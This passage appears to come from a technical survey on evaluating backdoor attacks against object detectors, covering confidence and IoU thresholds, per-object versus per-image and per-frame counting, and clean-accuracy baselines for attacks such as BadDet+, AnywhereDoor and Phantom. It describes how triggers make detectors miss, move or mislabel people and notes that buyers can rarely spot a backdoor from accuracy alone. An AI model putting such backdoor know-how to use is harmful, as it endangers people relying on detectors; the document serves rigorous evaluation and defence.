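Some rules handle this by counting only objects that the detector finds without the trigger. *AnywhereDoor* applies one cut-off to both outputs and divides by the number of boxes in the clean one, at least for its removal and misclassification attacks. The denominator then shrinks as the cut-off rises, so the disappearance rate can fall. Take three people:

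| Person | Confidence without trigger | Confidence with trigger |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 0.90 | 0.85 |
| 3 | 0.45 | 0.10 |

At a cut-off of 0.3, the detector finds all three people without the trigger but misses the third with it, so the attack success rate is 1 out of 3, or 33%. At 0.5, it misses the third person even without the trigger, so the rate is 0 out of 2.

### The thresholds that papers state

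| Paper | Confidence cut-off | IoU threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Chan and colleagues | above 0.5 | above 0.5 |
| *Mask-based Invisible Backdoor Attacks on Object Detection* | above 0.5 | above 0.5 |
| *AnywhereDoor* | 0.3 | above 0.5, but none for generation |
| Dunnett and colleagues | none stated for scoring | 0.5 |

Cheng and colleagues define success by comparing the detector's boxes with and without the trigger, so their rates depend on the cut-off used to produce those boxes. According to Dunnett and colleagues, the Align evaluation used an IoU threshold of 0.5. The generation formulas in *DETOUR* do not include confidence.

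*BadDet+* does not report its cut-off, which matters because the paper compares four detectors from different software packages. If it used each package's default, it may have scored the detectors at different cut-offs.

The BadDet+ attack also has a confidence boundary of its own, τ, which belongs to training. The penalty pushes down the raw score z that the detector gives to a triggered object's original class, and the strength of the push, relative to its maximum, is:

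Push = 1 / (1 + e^−(z − τ))

Many detectors compute confidence from z with the same function, but without τ. If τ were zero, which corresponds to a confidence of 0.5, the push would equal the confidence, so a box at 0.4 would get a push of 0.4 and a box at 0.05 a push of 0.05. Training would keep suppressing the original class below the boundary, but more weakly as the confidence fell, so the remaining confidences could settle at a low value above zero. Without the curve, a reader can't tell whether the 96.95% disappearance rate on FCOS would hold at a cut-off of 0.1.

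### How close the successes came to the cut-off

Under Chan and colleagues' rule, a drop in confidence from 0.51 to 0.49 counts as a disappearance, although a small change in lighting could cause the same drop. If many successes were drops this small, the attack would be far weaker than its success rate suggests.

Their figures largely remove this objection. The vanished boxes had an average confidence below 0.22, and more than 80% scored below 0.15, so fewer than one success in five can have scored between 0.15 and 0.5.

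This also gives a second point on the curve. On COCO, Faster R-CNN lost 80.0% of the people at a cut-off of 0.5. At least 80% of those losses would remain at a cut-off of 0.15:

0.80 × 80.0% = 64.0%

The paper gives similar figures for the other attacks, where the harder test is a higher cut-off. More than 80% of the changed boxes scored above 0.93 in the regional attack and above 0.85 in the global one. For Faster R-CNN, the resulting lower limits are:

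| Attack and dataset | Rate at 0.5 | Harder cut-off | Rate there, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disappearance, COCO | 80.0% | 0.15 | 64.0% |
| Disappearance, VOC | 67.3% | 0.15 | 53.8% |
| Regional misclassification, VOC | 88.2% | 0.93 | 70.6% |
| Global misclassification, VOC | 61.5% | 0.85 | 49.2% |
| Generation, VOC | 98.1% | 0.98 | 93.2% |

No attack in the table loses more than a fifth of its successes, even at cut-offs far stricter than most users would choose, so choosing 0.5 did little to inflate these results. The figures cover only the successes, so they don't show whether the people who stayed visible were detected with a confidence of 0.9 or just above 0.5. The disappearance rate at confidence cut-offs above 0.5 is therefore unknown.

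### How far a box can move before it stops counting

The IoU threshold works as a limit on how badly a box may fit. If a box of width w shifts sideways by d pixels and keeps its size, the height cancels out and the IoU depends only on the shift relative to the width:

IoU = (w − d) / (w + d)

Shifting a box sideways by a third of its width lowers its IoU with the original position to 0.5. For a box 100 pixels square, a shift of 25 pixels gives an IoU of 75 / 125 = 0.60, and a shift of 34 pixels gives 66 / 134 = 0.49. For a box 12 pixels wide, a shift of only 4 pixels gives 8 / 16 = 0.50. *BadDet* and *AnywhereDoor* require an IoU above 0.5, so this box would fail their rule, but it would pass a rule that requires at least 0.5.

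Solving the formula for d gives the largest shift that each threshold t allows:

d = w × (1 − t) / (1 + t)

| IoU threshold | Share of width | 100-pixel box | 12-pixel box |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 33% | 33.3 pixels | 4.0 pixels |
| 0.75 | 14% | 14.3 pixels | 1.7 pixels |
| 0.80 | 11% | 11.1 pixels | 1.3 pixels |
| 0.95 | 2.6% | 2.6 pixels | 0.3 pixels |

IoU falls quickly when a box is off both horizontally and vertically. A square box with 100-pixel sides that is shifted 19 pixels right and 19 pixels down has an IoU of 0.49 with its original position. A box centred on the object but 1.42 times the correct width and height has an IoU of 0.496, just under the 0.5 threshold.

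### Moved boxes that count as vanished objects

Suppose a trigger shifts the box of a 100-pixel-wide person sideways by 34 pixels but leaves the label and the confidence of 0.9 unchanged. No "person" box then has an IoU of at least 0.5 with the true box, so the rule records a disappearance. A car using this detector would still detect a person ahead, though it might misjudge the person's position.

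This could affect the UBA results of Dunnett and colleagues, who often saw stray boxes near the triggered objects. Some of the 28.65% of objects that "vanished" from FCOS may have kept a box that fitted too poorly to count.

A tester can separate the two outcomes by scoring the same output again at a much lower IoU threshold, such as 0.1. Objects that vanish at 0.5 but not at 0.1 probably have a misplaced box. But the looser threshold lets more neighbours interfere. At 0.1, the box of an equally large person standing up to 81 pixels to the side would count as a detection of the 100-pixel-wide person who vanished. The tester therefore needs to match each box to only one object.

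An attacker may also aim to move a box. *Phantom* (Huo, Ran and colleagues, CVPR 2026) uses an overlap between two ordinary objects as the trigger, such as a person standing in front of a sheep. One of the attack's four goals is mislocalisation, in which the sheep keeps its label but its box moves by a fixed offset.

The definitions in *Phantom* show how closely this goal is related to disappearance:

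- Disappearance: the output has no box of the original class at the original place.
- Mislocalisation: the output has no box of the original class at the original place, and it does have one at the shifted place.

Every successful mislocalisation therefore meets the formal condition for disappearance, even though the paper describes disappearance as suppressing the object entirely. A tester who wants to keep the two goals separate must also require that no misplaced box remains before counting a disappearance.

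Conversely, the overlap threshold can hide a successful attack. To plant the mislocalisation backdoor, the attacker adds a second "sheep" label to the right of the real one, and the two boxes must have an IoU of at least γ, which the attacker sets. If γ is 0.5 or more, a box at exactly the shifted place still counts as a correct detection of the sheep under the usual IoU threshold of 0.5. A stricter threshold would reveal the attack, as would checking which of the two places the box fits better.

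Across four versions of YOLO, mislocalisation succeeded in 78.5% to 83.1% of attempts on COCO and 92.8% to 94.8% on VOC. The differences between versions mean little. All the COCO success rates in the supplement to *Phantom* match multiples of 1/65, which suggests a test of only 65 attempts. If so, 78.5% and 83.1% are three attempts apart.

### What the BadDet+ sweep covers

To check how much their choice of IoU threshold mattered, Dunnett and colleagues scored BadDet+ at thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95 in steps of 0.05, on COCO and on traffic signs with fixed and random trigger positions. Attack success and TDR stayed stable up to 0.8, then began to fall.

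The team introduces the sweep as a test of misclassification, and the fall in success fits that, since a disappearance rate can't fall as the IoU threshold rises. The stable success rate is good evidence that the boxes with false labels closely overlap their objects. A box that is only shifted sideways has to stay within 11% of the object's width to reach an IoU of 0.8.

The stable TDR is weaker evidence because TDR was already low. On COCO with FCOS, only 2.78% of objects still had their original label at a threshold of 0.5, so TDR could fall by at most 2.78 points. The original BadDet attack left 75.94% of labels in place on the same detector, so its TDR could change far more, but the sweep covers only BadDet+.

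It also doesn't test thresholds below 0.5, which matter most for disappearance. Raising the threshold can only increase the disappearance rate, which is already 96.95%. Lowering it would show whether the detector had stopped detecting the objects or was still producing badly placed boxes for them. UBA would be the most useful attack to test this way because of its stray boxes.

The results provide little evidence about very small objects, because the trigger rules exclude any object under 40 pixels on its shortest side. The sweep varies only the overlap threshold. A similar sweep of the confidence threshold would show how strongly BadDet+ suppresses the original class.

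### Taking the thresholds from the system in use

A test of a particular product should use that product's confidence threshold. For example, if a camera raises an alarm for every "person" box with confidence above 0.6, the tester should score it at 0.6, even if other papers use a different threshold.

Without a product to copy, the tester can choose a cut-off the way a buyer would, by running the detector on clean images and deciding how many false boxes are acceptable. The buyer only has the backdoored detector, so that is the one to tune. Suppose the results are:

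| Cut-off | People missed, clean images | False boxes per 100 clean images | People missed, triggered images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 6% | 60 | 50% |
| 0.3 | 9% | 25 | 62% |
| 0.4 | 12% | 10 | 71% |
| 0.5 | 18% | 5 | 80% |
| 0.7 | 35% | 1 | 91% |

A buyer who accepts ten false boxes per 100 images would set the confidence threshold at 0.4, the lowest value that meets that limit. At this threshold, the attack hides 71% of people, compared with the 12% that the detector misses without the attack. The tester should fix the threshold before looking at the triggered images, because choosing it afterwards could add 20 percentage points to the result.

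Scoring each detector at the cut-off that produces ten false boxes per 100 clean images also makes comparisons between detectors fairer. One detector may give most people a confidence of 0.9 and another 0.45, even if both find them equally well. A shared cut-off of 0.5 would then delete most of the second detector's correct boxes even when no trigger is present.

Some systems need more than one confidence cut-off. A car might track anything scored above 0.3 but brake only for boxes above 0.7. An evaluation of this car can justifiably use 0.3 to test whether an attack makes a pedestrian disappear from tracking and 0.7 to test whether a phantom causes braking.

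The tester can derive the IoU threshold from the position error that the system tolerates. If a system can cope with a sideways error of up to a share r of the object's width, the matching threshold is:

t = (1 − r) / (1 + r)

A robot arm that drops a part when the box is off by more than 10% of the part's width needs an overlap threshold of 0.82. A warning light that only has to come on when somebody is nearby might tolerate an error of half a person's width, which gives a threshold of 0.33.

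## Counting successes by object, image or video frame

Once a tester has fixed the thresholds, each triggered object is either a success or a failure, but the published success rate still depends on how the tester combines these outcomes. An attack that works on 80% of objects can succeed on almost every image under one counting rule and on a third of images under another.

### One object or all of them

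Suppose each image contains five objects, and the attack works on each with a probability of 0.8, independently of the others. A tester who scores whole images can require a success on at least one object or on all five:

At least one: 1 − 0.2⁵ = 99.97% of images

All five: 0.8⁵ = 32.8% of images

With ten objects per image, the second rate falls to 10.7%. Crowded scenes therefore look easy to attack under the first rule and hard under the second.

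Real objects in one image aren't independent. They share the same lighting and blur, and in a global attack they share one trigger. Suppose the attack works on all five objects in 60% of images, and in the other 40% it works on each object with a probability of 0.5. The rate per object is still 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 80%, but the image rates move towards it:

| Outcomes within an image | Per object | At least one | All five |
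|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 80% | 99.97% | 32.8% |
| Partly correlated, as above | 80% | 98.8% | 61.3% |
| Always the same for all five | 80% | 80% | 80% |

A reader who knows only the rate per object therefore can't work out either image rate. The tester has to count both.

Images also differ in how many objects they contain. Suppose nine photographs show one person each and a tenth shows a crowd of 11. If the attack hides the nine people who are alone but nobody in the crowd, its success rate is 45% by person (9 of 20) and 90% by image (9 of 10). The rates differ because the crowded photograph has 55% of the weight in the first and 10% in the second.

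### Two image rules in one table

The appendix of *DETOUR* defines success per image, with a lenient rule for misclassification and a strict one for disappearance. These are its rates with a 50-pixel trigger in the corner:

| Goal | When an image counts | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Targeted misclassification | at least one object gets the target class | 84.72% |
| Untargeted misclassification | at least one object gets a wrong class | 83.05% |
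| Targeted disappearance | the detector finds no object of the chosen class | 99.78% |
| Global disappearance | the detector finds no object at all | 97.69% |

The two generation goals need only one phantom per image, and their rates are 100% and 99.74%.

With five independent objects per image, a rate of 84.72% under the "at least one" rule corresponds to only 31% of objects:

1 − (1 − 0.8472)^(1/5) = 0.31

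The 97.69% for global disappearance, counted under the "all" rule, would correspond to 99.5% of objects. Misclassification has lower rates even though its rule is easier to satisfy, so the true gap between the two kinds of attack is probably wider than in the table. The paper's headline figure of 94.16% averages all six goals, so it mixes both rules.

This conversion applies only if the experiments used the appendix formulas. Elsewhere, *DETOUR* describes the attack success rate as a percentage of objects. If the code counted objects, 84.72% is already the rate per object.

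Another weakness of the formula for targeted disappearance is that, read literally, it counts an image that never contained the chosen class as a success, because the detector finds no such object there. If half the test images had no people, and the attack hid everyone in 60% of the others, the rate would be 80%. The published results suggest that the test included few such images. An older attack scored 9.41% on this goal with a 70-pixel patch, so at most 9.41% of its test images lacked the chosen class.

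### Averaging over classes

*AnywhereDoor* lets the attacker choose at test time which class to remove, or which source class to turn into which destination class. The published success rate for these targeted attacks is the average over all possible choices. VOC has 20 classes, so there are 20 choices for removal. The paper's count for misclassification is 361 pairs of source and destination class, although 20 source classes with 19 destinations each would make 380.

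Every choice has the same weight in this average, however many objects it affects. VOC has 21 times as many people as buses. Suppose a test set contains 2,100 people and 100 buses, and a removal attack hides 50% of the people and 90% of the buses:

Average over classes = (50% + 90%) / 2 = 70%

Average over objects = (1,050 + 90) / 2,200 = 52%

The direction of the difference in the example is probably right. Lu and colleagues, who designed the attack, found that frequent classes were the hardest to attack, and they gave those classes more poisoned examples in the training batches. If frequent classes are still somewhat harder to attack, the class average is higher than the per-object rate.

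The weighting also affects comparisons within the results. On COCO, removing every object from Faster R-CNN's output succeeded in 97.1% of attempts, while removing one chosen class succeeded in 54.1%. Only the second figure is a class average, and if frequent classes are still the hardest, weighting it by objects would lower it further. The difference in weighting would then not explain the gap.

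### Objects that the detector misses anyway

Every detector misses some objects without a trigger, and the tester has to decide whether to include them. Suppose a detector misses 30 of 100 objects anyway, and the attack works on 60% of the other 70, which is 42 objects. Assume that the trigger has no effect on the 30:

| Attack | All objects | Only objects detected without the trigger |
|---|---|---|
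| Disappearance | (30 + 42) / 100 = 72% | 42 / 70 = 60% |
| Misclassification | 42 / 100 = 42% | 42 / 70 = 60% |

Counting all objects raises the disappearance rate, because objects the detector would have missed anyway count as successes. It lowers the misclassification rate, because an object that the detector never finds can't receive a false label. On these figures, a tester who counted all objects would conclude that hiding objects is much easier than relabelling them, although the attack works equally well for both goals.

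If the detector finds a share f of the objects without the trigger, and the attack works on a share s of those, the rates over all objects are:

Disappearance = 1 − f × (1 − s)

Misclassification = f × s

With s fixed at 60%, the choice hardly matters for a good detector and dominates the result for a poor one:

| Objects found without the trigger | Disappearance, all objects | Misclassification, all objects |
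|---|---|---|
| 95% | 62% | 57% |
| 70% | 72% | 42% |
| 40% | 84% | 24% |

Several papers count only objects that the detector found first. Yin and colleagues do this for their temperature-based attack on thermal cameras, as do Cheng and colleagues for Align's disappearance attack. In *Mask-based Invisible Backdoor Attacks on Object Detection*, a disappearance counts as a success only if the detector finds the object in the clean image and misses it in the triggered one.

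That paper also describes its rate as successes divided by the "total number of triggers inserted", which would include triggers on objects the detector never found. Its results fit the restricted count better. The disappearance rate for Faster R-CNN was 98.3%, so under the wider count the detector would have had to find at least 98.3% of all objects on clean images, which is unlikely given its clean mAP@50 of 74.06.

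Dunnett and colleagues instead divide by all triggered objects in *BadDet+*, though their minimum object size removes many that a detector would miss anyway.

The restricted count isolates the trigger's effect, but each detector is then tested on a different set of objects. A weak detector faces the attack only on the large, clear objects that it can find. A paper can avoid the choice by publishing four counts. For the example above they are:

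| | Found with the trigger | Missed with the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Found without the trigger | 28 | 42 |
| Missed without the trigger | 0 | 30 |

A reader can calculate either disappearance rate from these counts. The bottom left cell matters too, because a trigger sometimes makes a detector find an object it would otherwise miss.

### What the clean-detector control reveals

The definition in *BadDet* is ambiguous on this point. Chan and colleagues count the target-class boxes that "vanished on the triggers" and divide by the number of target-class "bboxes" in the clean test set. Those could be the annotators' boxes or the detector's own. With the figures from the example, the wording allows three rates:

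| Reading | Attacked detector | Clean detector, if the trigger has no effect |
|---|---|---|
| All missing objects / all objects | 72% | 30% |
| Newly missing objects / all objects | 42% | 0% |
| Newly missing objects / objects found before | 60% | 0% |

We can test the readings against the last column. Chan and colleagues ran clean detectors on the triggered images and found disappearance rates below 5% on both COCO and VOC. Under the first reading, a clean Faster R-CNN would have had to find more than 95% of the people in COCO's images with confidence above 0.5, despite the triggers.

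Its AP makes that hard to believe. If a detector reaches a recall of 0.95 at some cut-off, its AP is at least 0.95 times its precision there, because the evaluator uses the highest precision reached at each recall level or beyond. The backdoored Faster R-CNN had a person AP of 56.8 on clean COCO images. If the clean detector's AP was similar:

Precision ≤ 0.568 / 0.95 = 0.60

At least four in ten of the detector's confident "person" boxes would have been false. The team therefore probably didn't count a person as vanished if the detector had already missed them.

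Choosing between the other two readings is harder. On COCO, YOLOv3's disappearance rate was 57.4%, and its person AP fell by 57% in relative terms. If the detector found 75% of people when no triggers were present, and the 57.4% were a share of all people, the attack would have removed 57.4 / 75 = 77% of its detections, and AP should have fallen by roughly as much. The third reading fits better, as it does for Faster R-CNN on COCO, where both figures are 80%. It fits YOLOv3 on VOC poorly, so the evidence is only suggestive.

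The control mainly tested whether the trigger hides people simply by covering part of them. The trigger was half transparent, and fewer than 5% of objects disappeared from the clean detectors' output, so covering explains little of an 80.0% disappearance rate.

It explains more of a weak attack. With "sheep" as the target class, the attack's rate was 37.2% and the clean detector's was 4.7%. If covering and the backdoor act independently, the backdoor alone hides:

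(37.2 − 4.7) / (100 − 4.7) = 34.1%

As with generation attacks, the tester also has to run the backdoored detector without triggers, because the poisoning may have made it miss more objects in general.

### Counting video frames

Tests with physical triggers often use video and count frames. Ma, Abuadbba and colleagues (2025), in *Comprehensive Evaluation of Cloaking Backdoor Attacks on Object Detector in Real-World*, trained detectors to miss anyone wearing a blue T-shirt with a cartoon bear. They filmed 19 videos at 60 frames per second, about 11,800 frames in all, in settings including a meeting room, a car-park entrance and a basketball court. Their success rate is the share of tested frames in which the detector misses the wearer.

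They report rates for 16 attack videos in the main test. In a 17th, people walk away from the camera and hide the bear, so the team marked the rate as not applicable, and two further videos show an indoor crowd. The averages over the 16 videos are very high for most detectors, but a frame rate near 100% doesn't mean that the wearer stays hidden for a whole video:

| Detector | Average share of frames | Videos with the wearer hidden throughout |
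|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 | 97.9% | 11 of 16 |
| YOLOv4 | 98.6% | 9 of 16 |
| CenterNet | 99.0% | 12 of 16 |
| Faster R-CNN, attacker controls training | 94.0% | 4 of 16 |
| Faster R-CNN, poisoned data only | 14.3% | 0 of 16 |

In the first video, YOLOv3 missed the wearer in 88.63% of about 480 frames and found them in about 55. A surveillance system that raises an alarm at a single detection would have caught the wearer. One that needs half a second of unbroken detection (30 frames) might have missed them, depending on how those 55 frames were spread out. Counting by video also changes the ranking, because YOLOv4 missed the wearer in a larger share of frames but YOLOv3 missed them throughout more videos.

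The choice of frames matters as much as the unit. In one video, the camera starts behind the wearer and moves round to the front. Ma and colleagues write that the detector still finds the wearer when the bear is out of sight, yet they report success rates of 99.76% to 100% for YOLOv3, YOLOv4 and CenterNet on this video. These results are consistent only if the team left out the frames without a visible bear. Ma and colleagues use the term "tested frames" in their definition but don't specify which frames qualify.

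The trigger in *CIS-BA* is an arrangement of two objects, a person holding an umbrella overhead, and the attack makes the person vanish or appear as a stop sign. The paper explicitly limits its success rate to "positive" frames, those in which the two objects' bounding boxes satisfy the attacker's geometric conditions, and reports the share of them in which the attack works. Three of its nine videos contain 7,921 positive frames and 3,199 others, and the team uses the others to measure false activations. In the positive frames, YOLOv3 mislabelled the person 97.7% of the time. Dividing those successes by all 11,120 frames would have given about 70%.

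The published average for that test is 97.96%, slightly higher than 97.7%, because *CIS-BA* gives each video equal weight whatever its length. The study also attacks the person and the umbrella together, and then, as under the strict "all" rule, a frame counts only if both attacks succeed.

### Why thousands of frames can be a small sample

At 60 frames per second, consecutive frames are almost identical. If the detector misses a person in one frame, it will usually miss them in the next, so the second frame adds little information. Survey statisticians measure this loss with the design effect:

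Design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × r

Effective sample size = number of frames / design effect

Here m is the number of frames per video, and r is the correlation between the outcomes of two frames from the same video. The 19 T-shirt videos average about 620 frames each. With an illustrative r of 0.9:

Design effect = 1 + 619 × 0.9 = 558

Effective sample size = 620 / 558 = 1.1

Each video then carries about as much information as one independent observation. Filming for longer wouldn't help, because the effective size of one video can never exceed 1/r. Lower correlations also cost a great deal:

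| Correlation r | Effective observations in 620 frames |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 86 |
| 0.1 | 9.9 |
| 0.5 | 2.0 |
| 0.9 | 1.1 |

Neither video study reports r, but the rates for individual videos allow a rough estimate. If p is the average success rate:

r ≈ variance of the rate between videos / (p × (1 − p))

For the attack on Faster R-CNN with poisoned data only, this gives a correlation of 0.077 / 0.122 = 0.63. For YOLOv3, where nearly every video has a success rate close to 100%, it gives about 0.12. With these correlations, the roughly 10,700 frames in the 16 videos are equivalent to about 25 independent observations for Faster R-CNN and 130 for YOLOv3. The value of 0.9 is therefore too high for these two tests, although the frames are still far from independent.

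### Confidence intervals by resampling

A confidence interval should treat the video, not the frame, as the unit. The tester can calculate one by resampling:

1. Draw 16 videos at random from the 16, allowing repeats.
2. Calculate the average success rate of the videos drawn.
3. Repeat this several thousand times.
4. Take the range that contains the middle 95% of the averages.

The poisoned-data attack on Faster R-CNN shows how much this matters. Its average of 14.26% rests largely on two videos from the car-park entrance, with rates of 89.16% and 80.75%. The other 14 average 4.2%. Some draws contain neither of the two high videos and others contain several copies, so the averages vary widely:

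| Method | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|
| Treating 10,700 frames as independent | 13.6% to 14.9% |
| Resampling the 16 videos | 3.5% to 29% |

Even the wider interval may be too narrow, because the two videos with high rates come from the same entrance and so aren't fully independent. However, a third attack video from that entrance had a rate of only 5.21%.

Resampling fails when a test has very few videos or no failures. The three *CIS-BA* videos with changing arrangements had misclassification rates of 98.77%, 99.42% and 95.68% on YOLOv3. Resampling them only returns the range from the lowest rate to the highest. The videos show two people and two umbrellas in three combinations, all filmed indoors at 5.5 metres, so they are weak evidence for the paper's conclusion that the attack doesn't depend on the particular person or umbrella.

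In Ma and colleagues' two indoor-crowd videos, the attack had a 100% success rate on three detectors, so every resampled average is also 100%. A lower limit on the true success rate is more informative. If n independent trials all succeed, that rate is above 0.05^(1/n) with 95% confidence. Counting 480 frames as independent trials gives a lower limit of 99.4% per frame. Counting each video as one trial, which succeeds if the wearer stays hidden throughout, gives a lower limit of only 22% per video.

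A tester who counts objects should also allow for correlation within each photograph. Suppose 200 images contain five objects each, the attack works on 80% of the 1,000 objects, and the correlation within an image is 0.3. The design effect is 1 + 4 × 0.3 = 2.2, which leaves 455 effective observations and raises the margin of error from 2.5 to 3.7 percentage points. The tester should therefore resample whole images with all their objects. If the test places one trigger at a time, as in *BadDet+*, all copies of a photograph should be resampled together, because they show the same scene and are not independent.

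These intervals reflect only the variation due to the choice of test material. A detector retrained on the same poisoned data from a different random starting point could have a different success rate on the same videos. To measure the variation between training runs, the tester has to train several detectors and report the rate for each.

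## Measuring performance on clean images

On clean images, a backdoored detector's mAP often differs from a clean detector's by only a point or two. Whether that difference is meaningful depends on the two detectors' training setups, the mAP scale and how much scores vary between training runs.

### Training a clean twin

The tester needs a clean twin, a detector that differs from the backdoored one only in having no poison in its training data. The procedure has four steps:

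1. Train both detectors with the same architecture, starting weights, images and number of training steps.
2. Run both on the same test images without triggers.
3. Subtract the clean detector's scores from the backdoored detector's, for mAP and for the AP of each class involved in the attack.
4. Repeat the training from several random starting points, and report the average difference and its spread.

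Yin and colleagues call the result of the subtraction benign accuracy fluctuation (BAF):

BAF = backdoored detector's mAP on clean images − clean detector's mAP on the same images

A negative BAF is a loss. The team gives separate values for "person" and "car", the two classes in its attacks.

A backdoored detector and its clean baseline can easily differ in how much training they have had. For their tests on traffic signs, Dunnett and colleagues first trained a clean detector and then fine-tuned it on poisoned data to plant the BadDet+ backdoor. If the first detector is also the baseline, the backdoored one has had more training, which could raise or lower its score regardless of the poison's effect. A better baseline would be a copy of the first detector fine-tuned for just as long on clean images.

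In one of the physical tests by Yin and colleagues, the backdoored detector outscored the clean one by 9.2 points on people and 6.0 on cars. The poison is unlikely to have caused this gain. The team kept a tenth of its 788 clean car park frames for validation, so the scores may come from only about 79 similar images. The backdoored detector may also have learned from some of the 472 extra frames that showed the trigger. Either way, a comparison that can show a gain of 9 points could easily hide a loss of several points.

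### Variation between training runs

Dunnett and colleagues trained FCOS on traffic signs with five versions of the trigger, each time for a disappearance attack. The clean test images contain no triggers, but clean mAP still varied by 3 points:

| Trigger | Clean mAP |
|---|---|
| Blue | 54.82 |
| Green | 57.09 |
| Red | 55.57 |
| Yellow | 57.82 |
| Multi-coloured | 57.46 |

The colours may explain part of this, but much of it is probably chance. The team picked red and yellow because they blend into many traffic signs, yet yellow gave the highest score. The standard deviation of the five scores is 1.3 points. If that is typical of repeated training, the difference between two single runs has a margin of error of about:

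2 × 1.3 × √2 = 3.7 points

With five runs of each detector, the margin for the difference between the averages shrinks to:

2 × 1.3 × √(2/5) = 1.6 points

FCOS without a backdoor scored 58.5, higher than all five backdoored versions. This is weak evidence that the backdoor lowers performance on clean images, because if it had no effect, the model without a backdoor would have a one-in-six chance of scoring highest.

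In *FBAO*, Wang, Shen and colleagues test an attack of the same name, which adds faint random noise to an object to make the detector misclassify it. For each attack, they report the average, highest and lowest success rates over five runs, but they give only one clean mAP for each detector and dataset.

### Two scales, and points against percentages

Chan and colleagues report an mAP of 54.1 on clean COCO images for a backdoored YOLOv3. *CIS-BA* reports an mAP of 53.70 on COCO for a YOLOv3 without a backdoor. These figures are not directly comparable, because the first is mAP@50 and the second is mAP@50:95. On mAP@50, the *CIS-BA* detector scores 68.86.

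No formula converts one scale into the other, because the gap depends on how closely the boxes fit. Nor can a reader convert a fall on one scale into a fall on the other. The *FBAO* results give both scales for the same detectors, although the paper labels the stricter one "mAP50-90", perhaps by mistake:

| Detector and dataset | mAP@50, clean to backdoored | Fall | Stricter scale, clean to backdoored | Fall |
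|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5, COCO | 56.7 to 55.9 | 0.8 points (1.4%) | 37.2 to 36.5 | 0.7 points (1.9%) |
| YOLOv5, VOC | 78.0 to 77.5 | 0.5 points (0.6%) | 52.9 to 52.1 | 0.8 points (1.5%) |
| Faster R-CNN, COCO | 63.7 to 59.8 | 3.9 points (6.1%) | 37.5 to 34.5 | 3.0 points (8.0%) |
| Faster R-CNN, VOC | 70.5 to 69.6 | 0.9 points (1.3%) | 41.1 to 39.4 | 1.7 points (4.1%) |

On COCO, Faster R-CNN lost more points on mAP@50 than on the stricter scale, but a smaller share of its score. The relative loss is larger on the stricter scale in all four rows, possibly because the poisoned training made the boxes fit slightly worse. A paper that reports only mAP@50 would miss part of that loss.

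Reporting a drop in points or as a percentage can also change which of two drops looks larger. With the backdoor from *AnywhereDoor*, DETR's mAP@50:95 on COCO falls from 25.2 to 22.0. With the BadDet+ disappearance attack, DINO's falls from 50.4 to 44.43. DINO's drop is larger in points (5.97 versus 3.2) but smaller as a percentage of its starting mAP (11.8% versus 12.7%).

| Attack and detector | Fall in points | Fall in per cent |
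|---|---|---|
| AnywhereDoor, DETR | 3.2 | 12.7% |
| BadDet+, DINO | 6.0 | 11.8% |

BadDet+ lowers the score by almost twice as many points as AnywhereDoor, but AnywhereDoor's drop is a slightly larger percentage of the detector's original score. Readers can calculate either drop if a paper reports both the clean and the backdoored score.

Some papers don't distinguish percentage points from relative percentages. *CIS-BA* reports its largest fall in mAP@50, from 68.86 to 67.96, as 0.9%, but this is a fall of 0.9 points, or 1.3%. Chan and colleagues report that their attacks reduce mAP by under 10% without specifying which measure they mean. For a detector with an mAP of 40, a 10% loss is 4 points, while a 10-point loss is 25%.

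### Damage to one class

If mAP over K classes falls by x points and no class improves, a single class could have lost up to K × x points. COCO has 80 classes, so the fall of 0.90 points in *CIS-BA* could come from a loss of 72 points on "person" alone. Such a large loss is very unlikely when the attacker poisoned only 1.5% of the training images, but ruling it out would require the AP for "person".

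Chan and colleagues report clean AP for the target class, and Yin and colleagues report the change for both attacked classes. *AnywhereDoor*, *CIS-BA*, *FBAO* and *BadDet+* report only the average over all classes in their main clean results.

A misclassification attack involves two classes, and the class it relabels isn't always the one that suffers most. Yin and colleagues attacked cars in both of these tests on YOLOv5:

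| Attack | Change in person AP | Change in car AP | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cars become "persons" | −5.6 points | −3.4 points | 97.87% |
| Cars vanish | −0.5 points | −5.0 points | 98.54% |

This is probably because the backdoored detector sometimes treats a car without a trigger as if it had one. In the first attack, this produces a false "person" box, which lowers the precision for people. In the second, the detector misses the car. A tester who checked only the "car" class would have overlooked the larger loss in the first attack.

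For attacks that can target any class, such as AnywhereDoor, the tester should report the largest fall in clean performance for any one class as well as the average.

### What a user would notice

A user normally has no clean twin, since anyone who had one could use it instead. The user can compare the detector with published scores for the same architecture, with the seller's claims, or with the accuracy the job requires.

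Published scores are only a rough guide to how a clean detector should perform. For a clean Faster R-CNN on COCO, *AnywhereDoor* gives an mAP of 31.9, *BadDet+* 37.0 and *FBAO* 37.5. The backdoored detector in *FBAO* scores 34.5, which is higher than the clean one in *AnywhereDoor*. The clean baselines for YOLOv3 differ far more, at 27.3 in *AnywhereDoor* and 53.70 in *CIS-BA*. Details of training and software can evidently affect the score more than a backdoor does, so a user who saw a score 3 points below a published one would have little reason to suspect an attack.

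The seller's claims offer even less protection. An attacker who sells the finished detector can truthfully report its score with the backdoor in place, and the user's own test will confirm it. There may be no published score for a user's private images to compare against, so the user would notice a loss of accuracy only if the detector became too inaccurate for its job.

Someone with several detectors trained in the same way is better placed. For YOLOv3 on VOC 2007, Chan and colleagues report these clean scores:

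| Attack | Images poisoned | Clean mAP@50 | Clean person AP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generation | 10% | 78.7 | 83.4 |
| Regional misclassification | 30% | 74.8 | 81.4 |
| Global misclassification | 30% | 73.2 | 78.5 |

If a clean detector would do at least as well as the best of these three, the global attack lowers mAP by at least 5.5 points, ignoring variation between runs. A buyer comparing the three detectors might reject the third on accuracy alone, without suspecting a backdoor.

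### High success on a damaged detector

An attack's success rate is hard to interpret if the detector also performs badly without the trigger. These are disappearance results from *BadDet+*, with fixed trigger positions for the traffic signs:

| Attack | Detector and dataset | Clean mAP, before and after | Fall | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UBA | Faster R-CNN, COCO | 37.0 to 20.41 | 45% | 44.36% |
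| Morph | DINO, traffic signs | 59.3 to 41.35 | 30% | 64.29% |
| Morph | YOLOv5, traffic signs | 60.9 to 45.60 | 25% | 54.37% |
| BadDet+ | DINO, COCO | 50.4 to 44.43 | 12% | 97.60% |
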